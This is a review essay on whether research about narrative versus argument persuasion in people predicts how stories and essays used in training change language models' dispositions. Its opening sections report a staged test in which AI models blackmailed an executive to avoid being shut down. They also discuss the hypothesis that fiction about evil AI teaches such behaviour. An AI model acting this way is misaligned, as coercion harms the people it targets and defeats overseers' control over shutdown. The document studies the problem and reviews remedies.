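# Narrative transportation and argument as predictors of what changes a language model

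## Persuasion by story, persuasion by argument, and how text changes a model

Narrative transportation is a reader's absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling all focused on its events. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s to explain why stories change what people believe and do, often without stating any argument. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, also change with the text they take in, and a good deal of that text is fiction. It is not yet known whether the psychology of readers predicts anything about these models, but the answer could help companies choose training text.

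That interest became public in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a staged dilemma that the AI company Anthropic had given Claude and competitors' models the year before. Each model had access to an invented company's email, where it could learn that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did the same in 79% to 96%. The set-up left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has not seen the behaviour in real use.

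Anthropic attributed the blackmail behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X, reproduced in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more specific and more tentative explanation in their technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*. They hypothesise that a model falls back on what it learned from general text wherever its safety training does not cover a situation. On this account, the model in the blackmail test took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, with expectations that it "most likely" picked up from science fiction. Anthropic then trained models on two kinds of machine-written text: stories about AI characters who behave well, and documents explaining Claude's constitution,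 which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and act. A mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, according to the shorter public version, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. A developer with a limited budget for such text would want to know which kind is likely to help more.

In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, described a possible risk in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. If the training data mostly depicts AI systems that deceive and seize power, a model trained on it may be more likely to do the same when it acts as an AI. Warnings about misaligned AI could then help cause the behavior they describe. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 conference paper that describes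 itself as the first controlled study of the hypothesis, now provides some direct evidence. It found that extra training documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more.

None of this separates stories from arguments. A commenter under the Alignment Forum copy of Turner's essay proposed testing the idea by training a small model on gloomy documents, such as short stories about misaligned AI or the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues in essays that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The Next Web blamed both science fiction and earnest think-pieces. The phrase "internet text" also covers both. Researchers who study human readers do treat stories and arguments as working differently, so their work looks like a possible source of predictions about language models.

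### Stories, arguments and their readers

*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) defines a narrative as a connected series of events, typically the actions and experiences of one or more protagonists. It needs characters, the passage of time, and causes that link one event to the next. Expository text is non-fiction that explains, reports or argues, such as papers, essays, textbooks and risk analyses. The two differ in degree, since an essay may open with an anecdote and a novel may include a lecture.

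Take the claim that an AI system should let its operators switch it off. A story could carry it like this:

> On the night the hospital replaced its scheduling program, the old program came across a letter that would have ruined the administrator. It closed the letter, finished the morning's rota and left notes for its replacement. It shut down at six, and the ward opened on time.

An argued case for the same claim:

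> An AI system should let its operators switch it off, because nobody can yet check its judgement well enough to know when it would be right to resist. Operators can restart a system they were wrong to switch off, but a system that wrongly resists may do irreversible harm.

The second message has explicit premises, so a reader can dispute them. A reader might object, for example, that a restart does much more harm when the system runs a ventilator. Psychologists call this counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. The first message never states its claim, so a reader can find it sentimental or far-fetched but has no premise to deny. Readers still generalise from it. Green and Appel describe a study in which participants read a story about students dropping out of high school, and experimenters told some of them that the case was not typical. The story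 still influenced those readers' beliefs about why students drop out.

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour caused by a story, whether true or invented. Argument-based persuasion is such a change caused by a message that openly states a claim and gives reasons or evidence for it. According to transportation theory, one reason stories persuade is that readers absorbed in them counterargue less. Identification is narrower than transportation and means taking on one character's perspective, goals and feelings. The two tend to occur together, but a reader can be absorbed in a plot without identifying with any character.

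The best-known theory of argument-based persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986 ("model" here means a theory about people). Elaboration is "the extent to which a person scrutinizes the issue-relevant arguments" in a message, according to a definition quoted on the reference site TheorizeIt. People who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route, where the quality of the arguments decides the outcome. Others take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues such as the speaker's expertise or good looks. In one experiment, researchers told undergraduates about a new exam policy that would start in either one year or ten, and supported it with strong or weak arguments. The students whom the policy would affect thought harder about it. The theory predicts that strong arguments become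 more persuasive to such readers and weak ones less so. It also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and guide behaviour better. Stories fit this theory badly because an absorbed reader concentrates hard, as on the central route, but focuses on the events and gives little thought to the merits of any claim.

There is a second contrast, between fiction and fact, which people often run together with the contrast between story and argument. All four combinations exist:

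| | Presented as fact | Presented as fiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Story** | A patient's testimonial, a news report of an accident | A novel, a feature film |
| **Argument or explanation** | An essay, a textbook, a risk analysis | A philosopher's lecture inside a novel |

Much of the research on readers compares stories with arguments, and health studies often use short personal testimonials as their stories. The evidence on whether it matters if a text is presented as fact or fiction is thinner and mixed. Green and Appel report that labelling the same text as fact or as fiction usually made no difference to transportation, although in one set of studies a "fact" label led some readers to examine the arguments inside a story more critically.

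The distinction matters for the Anthropic case because the two kinds of training text differed in both form and fictional status. The stories were plainly fictional. The most effective explanatory documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, so they looked factual even though a machine had made them up. If one kind worked better than the other, the reason might be the story form, the fictional status or the subject matter. Asking whether "fiction or analysis" changes a model more compares only the top right and bottom left cells of the table.

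### How text reaches a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). During training on documents, an algorithm computes a loss for each token, −log *p*(next token | preceding text), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, applying the same rule to a novel as to a risk analysis.

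Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a vast, loosely filtered body of text, much of it from the internet. Some developers add midtraining, a stage on a smaller and more selected set of documents. In Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), for example, models learn the content of the document that describes their intended behaviour before the training meant to instil that behaviour. Post-training then uses example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or rewards to turn a text predictor into the Assistant, the helpful character that users meet in a chat. A persona is any character that a model can play, including a villain, and the Assistant is one of many.

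Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of material. In synthetic document fine-tuning, that material is machine-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues used this method for both their stories and their constitution documents, then trained the model on ordinary chat examples so that it could hold a conversation.

Unlike training, a prompt, which is the text a user or developer gives a finished model, affects the model's answers in the current conversation without changing its weights. The next conversation starts without that text unless someone supplies it again. Human readers have no such clean division, since a novel changes a reader's mood and memory at once. So it is not obvious whether prompting or training corresponds to "reading" in the psychologists' sense. Giving a model a story in its prompt and then a questionnaire looks most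 like a psychology experiment, but Anthropic's problem was about training, and a result from prompts does not settle it.

The kind of change measured also matters, because a model may say that blackmail is wrong and still blackmail someone in a test. A disposition, unlike a fact the model can recite, is a tendency to choose, prefer or act in a certain way across situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without absorbing it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled its content better also did better on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test, which they take as a sign that the models had done at least somewhat more than memorise the text. The models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so a gap remained between memorising the constitution and absorbing it.

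The usual measure of a bad disposition is the misalignment rate, the share of test cases in which a model takes the option its developers regard as harmful or disloyal. A low rate on a single test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

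### Three ways a human finding could carry over

If an experiment shows that stories shift a model's dispositions more than essays do, and the same holds for people, one explanation would be that the same mechanism operates in both. Some process in the model would play the role that focused attention, imagery and feeling play in a reader, and would weaken whatever in the model resists a message. This explanation doesn't require the model to feel anything, only that the same changes to a text have the same effects on models and people. Several experiments that Green and Appel review found that putting the parts of a story in random order lowers transportation. If the explanation is right, a shuffled story should also shift a model less than the original does, even though it contains the same sentences.

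A model might also respond to a story as a person would because it has learned to imitate how people respond. It learns to continue human writing, which includes reviews, diaries and forum posts in which people tell how a book changed them. The nearest thing to support for this in Anthropic's work is a remark by Kutasov and colleagues that a model's knowledge of personas is "heavily informed by human psychology". For that reason they wrote stories whose AI character shows good mental health, sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. They expected the Assistant to carry those habits into new situations as a healthy person might. But they do not know whether the psychological content mattered, and think that any stories about a kind and ethical AI may have been enough. Their remark is also about the psychology of the character the model plays, rather than the psychology of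 a reader.

If stories affect a model because it imitates human readers, and not because it shares a mechanism with them, it might not reproduce every effect that stories have on people. People write that a novel moved them, but seldom that it stopped them from raising objections, because they seldom notice. A model that learned from their writing could reproduce the popular picture of what stories do and miss the drop in objections that experimenters measured. Imitation also explains the effects of prompts better than the effects of training. In a conversation, a persona can react to the story in front of it, but in document training the weights change according to the loss, with no simulated reader in between.

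Or the outcomes may match for reasons unrelated to absorption. Stories might do better in training because they show an AI making a decision in a concrete situation, somewhat like the test, while essays discuss AI in general. In that case, a researcher could notice the match afterwards but could not have reliably predicted it, and it might disappear with longer stories or a different test.

Psychologists' findings about people can justify predictions about cases not yet tried on a language model only if a shared mechanism or imitation gives some reason to think that people and models respond to the same changes. Imitation is the weaker reason, and it supports predictions only about the kinds of response that people have written down. A long run of matches between people and models with no known link would also deserve some weight, mainly because it would make coincidence harder to believe.

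Even if people and models share a mechanism, it might not be transportation. A meta-analysis cited by Green and Appel found that people understand and recall narratives more easily than expository text, and one proposed reason is that stories follow a familiar structure. If models also learn more readily from text with a familiar structure, a finding about people could carry over to models for that reason, but it would concern comprehension and memory and have little to do with a reader's absorption in the story.

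## Whether stories persuade people more than arguments do

Some researchers test whether stories persuade people by comparing those who took in a story with those who received no message on the subject, which measures whether the story had any effect. Others compare a story with a non-narrative message that has the same aim, such as a leaflet or an interview with an expert. Only the second comparison can establish whether stories persuade people more than arguments do, and the differences there are smaller and less certain. Researchers who work on language models can likewise compare a model trained on stories with the same model before that training, or with a copy trained on essays instead.

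### Stories against no message

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined experiments in which the control group received no message or an unrelated one. It looked separately at beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviours. For cancer screening, a belief might be that screening finds tumours early, and an attitude that it is worth the discomfort. An intention would be a plan to book an appointment, and a behaviour would be turning up for it.

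The effect size is the correlation, *r*, between exposure to a story and agreement with it. A correlation of 0 would mean the story made no difference. For beliefs *r* was .17 (37 results, 7,376 participants), for attitudes .19 (40 results, 7,132 participants) and for intentions .17 (28 results, 5,211 participants). It was highest for behaviour, at .23, but that figure comes from only five results and 978 participants.

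Other researchers report a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. When the groups are equal in size, *r* converts to *d* like this:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

For attitudes, *d* = 0.38 / √(1 − 0.0361), or about 0.39. On average, people who took in a story ended up about four tenths of a standard deviation closer to its position than people who did not. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person from the story group will agree with the story more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the story had no effect.

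Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, found a lower average in experiments with radio, television and film, excluding printed stories. Across 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved people by an average of 0.24 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values for the average) of 0.14 to 0.33. Estimates were close to 0.3 for beliefs, attitudes and intentions, and 0.21 for behaviour. Effects averaged 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the interval included zero.

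A story needs only a small effect to outperform an unrelated programme or no message at all. In one trial listed in the appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, 193 people watched either a sitcom written to increase understanding of Western Muslims or episodes of *Friends*. In another, 100 Nigerians either saw a film about the stigma of HIV or received no message. If the people who see the story in such a trial become more tolerant, the reason may be something they learned from it, which a good lecture might also have taught them.

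### Stories against another message

*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants. The average advantage of stories over non-narrative messages was *r* = .063. That converts to a *d* of about 0.13, a third of the 0.39 from Braddock and Dillard's result for attitudes. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the person who received the story would be more persuaded about 54% of the time.

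Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found almost the same figure. They analyzed 14 experiments that tested people both immediately and after a delay. In the immediate tests, which had 2,834 participants, stories had an average advantage of 0.14, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.24. The advantage was 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but there was no detectable advantage for beliefs (0.02). Twelve of the 14 experiments were about health, so the agreement with Shen and colleagues is still mostly evidence about health messages.

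The results differ when stories are compared with statistics. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. A 2023 meta-analysis of 50 studies with 13,113 participants found almost no overall difference between the two kinds of evidence (*r* = .016, confidence interval −.014 to .045, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.03).

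Rahmani and colleagues also looked for experiments that compared a broadcast or filmed story with a non-narrative message containing equivalent information. They found only 14 such comparisons, in 12 papers. Stories had an average advantage of 0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.60, so non-narrative messages could be slightly better or stories could be much better. The estimates for separate outcomes were even less certain. The highest was 0.44, for attitudes, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.43. The estimate for beliefs was 0.01.

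Stories had about the same advantage over equivalent non-narrative messages (0.23) as over no message (0.24). These figures come from different experiments on different subjects, so subtracting one from the other gives no usable estimate of the non-narrative messages' effect. The small difference therefore doesn't show that those messages had almost no effect. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that stories may be only slightly more persuasive.

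| Meta-analysis | Rival to the story | Size | Average advantage of the story (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | No message or an unrelated one | 5 to 40 results per outcome | 0.35 to 0.47, depending on the outcome |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 63 comparisons | 0.24 |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-narrative health message | 25 studies, 9,330 participants | 0.13 |
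| Oschatz and Marker | Non-narrative message | 14 experiments, 2,834 participants | 0.14 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Non-narrative message with equivalent information | 14 comparisons | 0.23, not distinguishable from zero |
| The 2023 meta-analysis | Statistical evidence | 50 studies, 13,113 participants | 0.03 in size, not distinguishable from zero |

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences. Several of their experiments found that people enjoyed the story more than the equivalent message. None of the experiments that compared the two forms let people choose whether to watch, so nobody has tested the idea properly. If it is right, it removes one reason to expect stories to work better on language models, because a training algorithm processes every document its developers supply, whether or not it is entertaining.

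### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that "non-narrative" covers very different kinds of messages. In one of the trials that Rahmani and colleagues used, women in Los Angeles received one of two 11-minute films about cervical cancer, either a story or an interview with a doctor. In another, 442 African American women in church groups listened to either a fictional story about colorectal cancer or an expert interview with the same information. Research on statistical evidence can involve a narrower contrast, in which both versions of a message openly make the same claim, but one supports it with a single patient's case and the other with figures for thousands of patients. Such an experiment compares two arguments, one of which contains a small story.

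How persuasive a story looks in an experiment also depends on the quality of the argument it is compared with. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, re-analysed meta-analyses of 30 choices in the design of persuasive messages. Strong arguments had an average advantage over weak ones of *r* = .19, and messages with more evidence had an advantage of .225 over those with less. The advantage of narrative over non-narrative messages, recalculated from Shen and colleagues' data, was .067. The difference between a strong argument and a weak one is therefore about three times as large as the difference between a story and a non-story, so a story can look persuasive in an experiment because the argument it was compared with was weak.

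Whether stories persuade better also seems to depend on the outcome measured. None of the direct comparisons found a clear advantage for stories in changing beliefs. Oschatz and Marker found stories more effective at changing intentions, as did Zebregs and colleagues, but only Oschatz and Marker found them more effective at changing attitudes. Zebregs and colleagues suggest that evidence works better when it matches the outcome, since statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. This explanation fits the results for beliefs and intentions, but it predicts the opposite of what Oschatz and Marker found for attitudes. The two analyses most likely conflict because Zebregs and colleagues compared stories only with statistics.

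Even the contrast between beliefs and the other outcomes is uncertain. Oschatz and Marker had only five experiments that measured beliefs immediately, and the interval for beliefs (−0.12 to 0.17) overlaps the one for attitudes (0.04 to 0.30). O'Keefe had already reported, from research on many kinds of message, that average effects are about the same whichever of these outcomes researchers measure.

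The medium is especially relevant to a comparison with language models because the stories given to them are text. Shen and colleagues found a significant advantage for stories in audio and video but not in print. When O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed the same data with their own methods, they found a small but significant advantage for printed stories (*r* = .055). In Oschatz and Marker's immediate tests, stories had a larger advantage in print (0.23) than in audio and video (0.08), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference when stories were compared with no message. These findings give no good reason to expect stories to lose their effect as text.

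Whether a story is fictional has no clear effect on how well it persuades. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results. Oschatz and Marker found an immediate advantage for stories of 0.07 in the seven experiments with fictional stories and 0.09 in the four with factual ones, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The evidence that fiction persuades better than argument is therefore weaker than the evidence that stories in general do.

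Topic and audience account for some of the remaining variation. Shen and colleagues found that stories helped in messages about preventing or detecting disease but had no significant effect in messages that asked people to give something up. In the 2023 meta-analysis, narrative evidence likewise had an advantage over statistics in health messages about prevention. In *Narratives or not?*, an experiment on promoting HPV vaccination, non-narrative infographics suited people who were not yet ready to act, while either format worked for people already considering vaccination.

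These last findings don't fit well with the idea that stories persuade by lowering resistance. If that were so, stories should have their greatest advantage with people who have the most objections, such as smokers being asked to quit or people who have no plans to get vaccinated. The results lean the other way, though they are not a direct test, since people can be unready to act without having any objections.

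### How well an average predicts the next case

Suppose a health agency has written one story and one leaflet and wants to know which will work better. An average advantage for stories does not settle that, because the effect varies from one pair of messages to another. A confidence interval describes where the average probably lies, and it becomes narrower as researchers add experiments. A prediction interval describes where the effect in the next comparable experiment will probably lie. A common formula for it is

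*M* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

where *M* is the average effect, *SE* is the uncertainty about that average, and *t* is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many experiments. The remaining term, *τ*, is the standard deviation of the true effects, that is, how much the effect really differs between experiments. More experiments reduce *SE* but leave *τ* where it is, so a prediction interval can stay wide however much research accumulates.

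O'Keefe and Hoeken report an average effect of *r* = .067 in favour of stories over non-narrative messages, with a confidence interval of .028 to .105 and a 95% prediction interval of −.107 to .237. In standardised differences, the prediction interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.49. The average is almost certainly above zero, but the next comparison could easily favour the non-narrative message. The prediction interval implies that the standard deviation of the true effects (*τ*) is about .08, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the non-narrative message should be more persuasive in roughly one comparison in five.

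The prediction interval is wider still for comparisons of statistical and narrative evidence. O'Keefe and Hoeken used an older meta-analysis with 16 results and 1,836 participants, in which statistics were slightly more persuasive on average, by .044. The interval ran from −.307 to .385, so either kind of evidence is quite likely to be more persuasive in the next experiment.

Stories are typical in this respect. Of the 30 prediction intervals that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated, 28 included zero. Specifying the conditions more closely helped little. They found that stories had a significant average advantage in six conditions, including print, but in each one the prediction interval extended further below zero than the average was above it. They add that the averages may be too high, since experiments with small effects may be less likely to be published. Rahmani and colleagues found little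 sign of such a bias in their own collection.

*Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* reports that a narrative persuaded people less than a non-narrative text did. People read one of the two texts about a product called BenoZenad, then rated their support for licensing it. The researchers had predicted no difference, but the average rating was 63 for the non-narrative text and 58 for the narrative, a standardised difference of 0.18. That is slightly larger than the average advantage of stories, but in the opposite direction. It falls only just inside the prediction interval, whose lower limit is about −0.22, but a single result near the edge is little reason to revise an average drawn from many experiments.

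Some of the variation comes from differences between readers. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) gave identical messages to three separate samples of people. The stories' effects on absorption and counterarguing differed between the samples in both direction and size.

Most of these experiments make the problem worse by using a single example of each form, which is like comparing one man with one woman to find out how men and women differ. Many are also too small. An experiment needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of *r* = .10, but the median experiment in O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection had 161. Researchers who work with language models can avoid the first problem more easily than psychologists can, by testing hundreds of matched pairs of texts. A model experiment with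 one set of stories and one set of essays has much the same weakness as the experiments on people.

The strongest prediction this evidence allows is about the average over many pairs of messages, each made up of a story and a non-narrative message with the same content. When researchers test people immediately afterwards, the stories should be more persuasive by about 0.15 standard deviations on attitudes and intentions, and roughly as persuasive on beliefs. The non-narrative message should do better in about a fifth of the pairs. The prediction is more secure for intentions than for attitudes, where the stories' advantage could disappear or reverse if the non-narrative messages rely on statistics.

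Only the direction of this prediction could carry over to language models, because a standardised difference depends on how much people differ from one another, and repeated runs of one model vary for other reasons and by other amounts. A model's closest equivalent to an attitude or intention is a disposition, and its closest equivalent to a belief is a fact it can recite. If the human findings hold for models, stories should change dispositions slightly more than matched expository text does in most pairs, and should have no advantage in teaching facts. A single experiment in which the expository text had more effect would not refute this prediction.

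## What happens in an absorbed reader

The average advantage of stories is small and unreliable, and it would be easier to predict if researchers knew what produced it. The usual explanation is that readers focus on the events of a story and picture them, which leads them to have feelings about those events. In this account, readers then raise fewer objections and end up with beliefs that fit the story.

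Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed this chain and ran the first experiments on it. They took the idea of transportation from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home and comes back somewhat changed. They also proposed two ways absorption could change beliefs that don't depend on objections. A story may feel like something the reader has lived through, and people form strong attitudes from direct experience. The reader may also grow fond of a character and give more weight to that character's experiences and beliefs.

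### How researchers measure absorption

Green and Brock's Transportation Scale is a questionnaire with 11 general statements and four about images from the story. After reading, people rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 15 to 105. The scale includes statements about attention ("I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it"), emotion ("The narrative affected me emotionally"), and imagery ("While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Katie"). Agreeing with some statements, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative," lowers the total.

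Absorption scores change when the story changes. Green and Brock gave each of 38 students one of two equally long versions of a story about a little girl in a shopping mall. Students averaged 73.9 when a stranger murders her and 62.3 when a clown blowing bubbles gives her a fit of giggles. Scores were almost uncorrelated with how much a person enjoys thinking in general (*r* = .09), which is one of Green and Brock's reasons for treating absorption as different from the scrutiny of arguments.

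The scale's statements form three clusters, for thinking, emotion and imagery, but only the full scale predicted beliefs consistently. When Green and Brock used the clusters separately, fewer than a fifth of the comparisons gave a reliable result. It is therefore unclear whether emotion has to follow imagery, or whether either alone would be enough to change beliefs.

Other measures track absorption as it happens. Green and Appel describe research in which people did reaction-time and memory tasks during film excerpts, and their attention was most focused at the suspenseful moments. Researchers have also recorded heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity. These are hard to interpret, since a brain region that is active during a story is also involved in many other processes. In Gerrig's original theory, an absorbed reader loses access to the real world, but research using continuous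 ratings found that more absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world. Absorbed readers seem to have access to their own knowledge and memories, and may be using them to support the story.

### Green and Brock's four experiments

The first three experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Nuland wanted to describe how bodies die and made no argument about crime or psychiatry, but readers could still draw conclusions from the story. Green and Brock therefore asked students how common such stabbings are, whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised, whether the world is just and whether crime pays. The fourth experiment used "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a boy and his dog starving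 on an ice floe. Neither attacks the other, and a pilot rescues them. This time the questions were mostly about loyalty and friendship.

| Experiment | Students | Instructions compared | Average transportation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | None | No comparison |
| 2 | 69 | Immerse yourself / read attentively / look for hard words | 73.9 / 70.7 / 65.0 (not a reliable difference) |
| 3 | 274 | Immerse yourself / read attentively | No reliable difference |
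| 4 | 258 | Read attentively / look for hard words | 63.8 / 59.0 (a reliable difference) |

In the first three experiments, Green and Brock split readers into more and less absorbed halves. The more absorbed half gave answers closer to the story. They rated violence as more common by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and liked Katie more by 0.7 to 0.9. Single experiments often showed no reliable difference on a particular belief, but the three combined showed reliable differences on all four beliefs.

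Objections were harder to measure. Researchers usually ask people to list their thoughts, then count those for and against the message. Someone who has read a proposal for new exams might write that the exams are a bad idea, but readers of the murder story wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any claim. In Experiment 2, Green and Brock added a task named after Pinocchio. After answering the other questions, students went back through the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half.

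That is a large difference, but it comes from 69 students. Absorption may have stopped readers from noticing faults, or noticing faults may have spoiled their absorption. Readers also did the task last, so it measured what they would criticise afterwards, not what they objected to while reading.

To test whether absorption changes beliefs, researchers have to change how absorbed readers are. Green and Brock's first attempts had little success. Telling students to imagine that they were Katie's sister made no reliable difference. Telling them to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader seemed to lower absorption a little, but some students said they got caught up in the story and couldn't keep to the task. In Experiment 4, Green and Brock used a less gripping story and made students confirm that they understood the instructions. Looking for hard words then lowered the transportation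 score by about five points.

Beliefs changed as well. On a 7-point scale of agreement with the story, students who read attentively averaged 4.86 and those looking for hard words averaged 4.65. Control groups, who read an unrelated story or none, averaged 4.50. Attentive reading raised agreement by 0.36 points, and looking for hard words cut that gain by more than half.

This is the best evidence in the paper that absorption changes beliefs, but it has weaknesses. Students looking for hard words remembered the plot slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for memory of the plot, the difference in beliefs was no longer reliable (*p* = .10), although it remained reliable when they adjusted for a different measure of comprehension (*p* = .04). Looking for hard words might also weaken the effect of an essay, because it draws attention away from the content of any text. The experiment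 had no essay group, so it can't show whether absorption in a story did something that attention to an argument would not. Green and Brock counted false notes only in Experiment 2, where their instructions did not reliably change absorption, so none of their experiments tested the whole chain from absorption to fewer false notes to changed beliefs.

### Fiction labels and false facts

All four experiments also varied whether students thought the story was true. Some read that it came from a newspaper or a historical review, and others that it was from a fiction magazine. In Experiment 3, a third group read that it was a physician's dream, reported at a conference on dreams. The labels made no reliable difference to absorption in any experiment, and they did not affect beliefs when Green and Brock analyzed all the students together.

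The label might have had no effect because many students forgot it. In each of the first three experiments, about a third could not say correctly whether the story was supposed to be true. But even among those who could, the few differences had no consistent direction. Readers of "fiction" agreed more with the story about violence in Experiment 1, while readers of "fact" agreed more on two other beliefs in Experiment 2. In Experiment 4, students had to mark the correct label before reading. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards, and the label still had no detectable effect. But with about 80 readers per label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

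The later studies in Green and Appel's review mostly agree. Where a "fact" label did make some readers more critical, those readers may have checked the arguments more closely because they thought the writer was vouching for them.

Readers also pick up false statements from fiction. Green and Brock cite 1991 work by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, whose readers seemed to add false claims from a story, such as "mental illness is contagious", to their beliefs about the real world. Earlier evidence had suggested that people store facts from stories separately. The story was about a student kidnapped as a birthday prank. When Green and Brock gave it to 137 students, it scored 60 for transportation, compared with 70 to 75 for the murder story. People may therefore pick up false beliefs from fiction without being deeply absorbed.

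One explanation builds on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers are less willing or less able to make that effort. An absorbed reader could then believe a false statement because they never stopped to reject it.

### Why an absorbed reader might resist less

Michael Slater and Donna Rouner extended the elaboration likelihood model to stories in 2002. In their version, absorption in the plot and identification with characters replace the original model's personal stake in the subject. An absorbed reader is living through the events with the character and cannot raise objections at the same time.

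Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 entertainment overcoming resistance model deals more with motives. People who feel that a message threatens their freedom to decide for themselves often respond with reactance, a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which combines 33 studies, found that language more threatening to freedom increased both anger (*r* = .21) and negative thoughts (*r* = .17). A story may avoid this reaction because its audience sees it as entertainment and does not notice an attempt to persuade. Readers also enjoy being absorbed and may not want to spoil the experience by finding fault.

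These accounts explain the lack of objections differently, which leads to different predictions. If absorbed readers have no attention to spare, they should raise objections once they finish the story and look back at it. Green and Brock asked readers to look back and find fault, and the absorbed readers still circled less than half as many passages as the others. This result fits a lack of motivation, or acceptance of the story, better than a temporary shortage of attention.

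If stories persuade because they hide their intent, they needn't be absorbing. A story should work as long as readers don't suspect its purpose, and lose its advantage once they do. Research on reactance supports this idea only indirectly, because it compares different wordings, not stories with arguments. A tactful essay might provoke as little reactance as a story.

### How strong the links are

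Stories seem to meet less resistance than non-narrative messages on average. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined 15 results from nine experiments that compared the two and found that resistance was 0.21 standard deviations lower for stories. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the story would be less resistant about 56% of the time. Ratcliff and Sun also combined 63 results from 25 studies on how engaged people were with a story. People who were more engaged resisted less, but the correlation was only −.131.

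Absorption is much more closely related to agreement. Van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti (2016), in *Ethical Implications of Story Domain, Teller, and Receiver for the Narrative Transportation*, found an average correlation of .32 between transportation and persuasion across 101 results with 16,137 participants. The average ranged from .19 in health studies to .45 in marketing studies.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a chain in which lower resistance does all the work. If absorption were related to agreement only through resistance, the correlations would multiply:

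*r*(absorption, agreement) = *r*(absorption, resistance) × *r*(resistance, agreement)

The first term on the right is −.131. The second cannot be lower than −1, so the product cannot exceed .131, about two fifths of .32. The calculation is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies and imprecise questionnaires weaken correlations. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the connection between absorption and agreement comes from something else. Readers' feelings about the characters may contribute, or people who already agree with a story may find it more absorbing.

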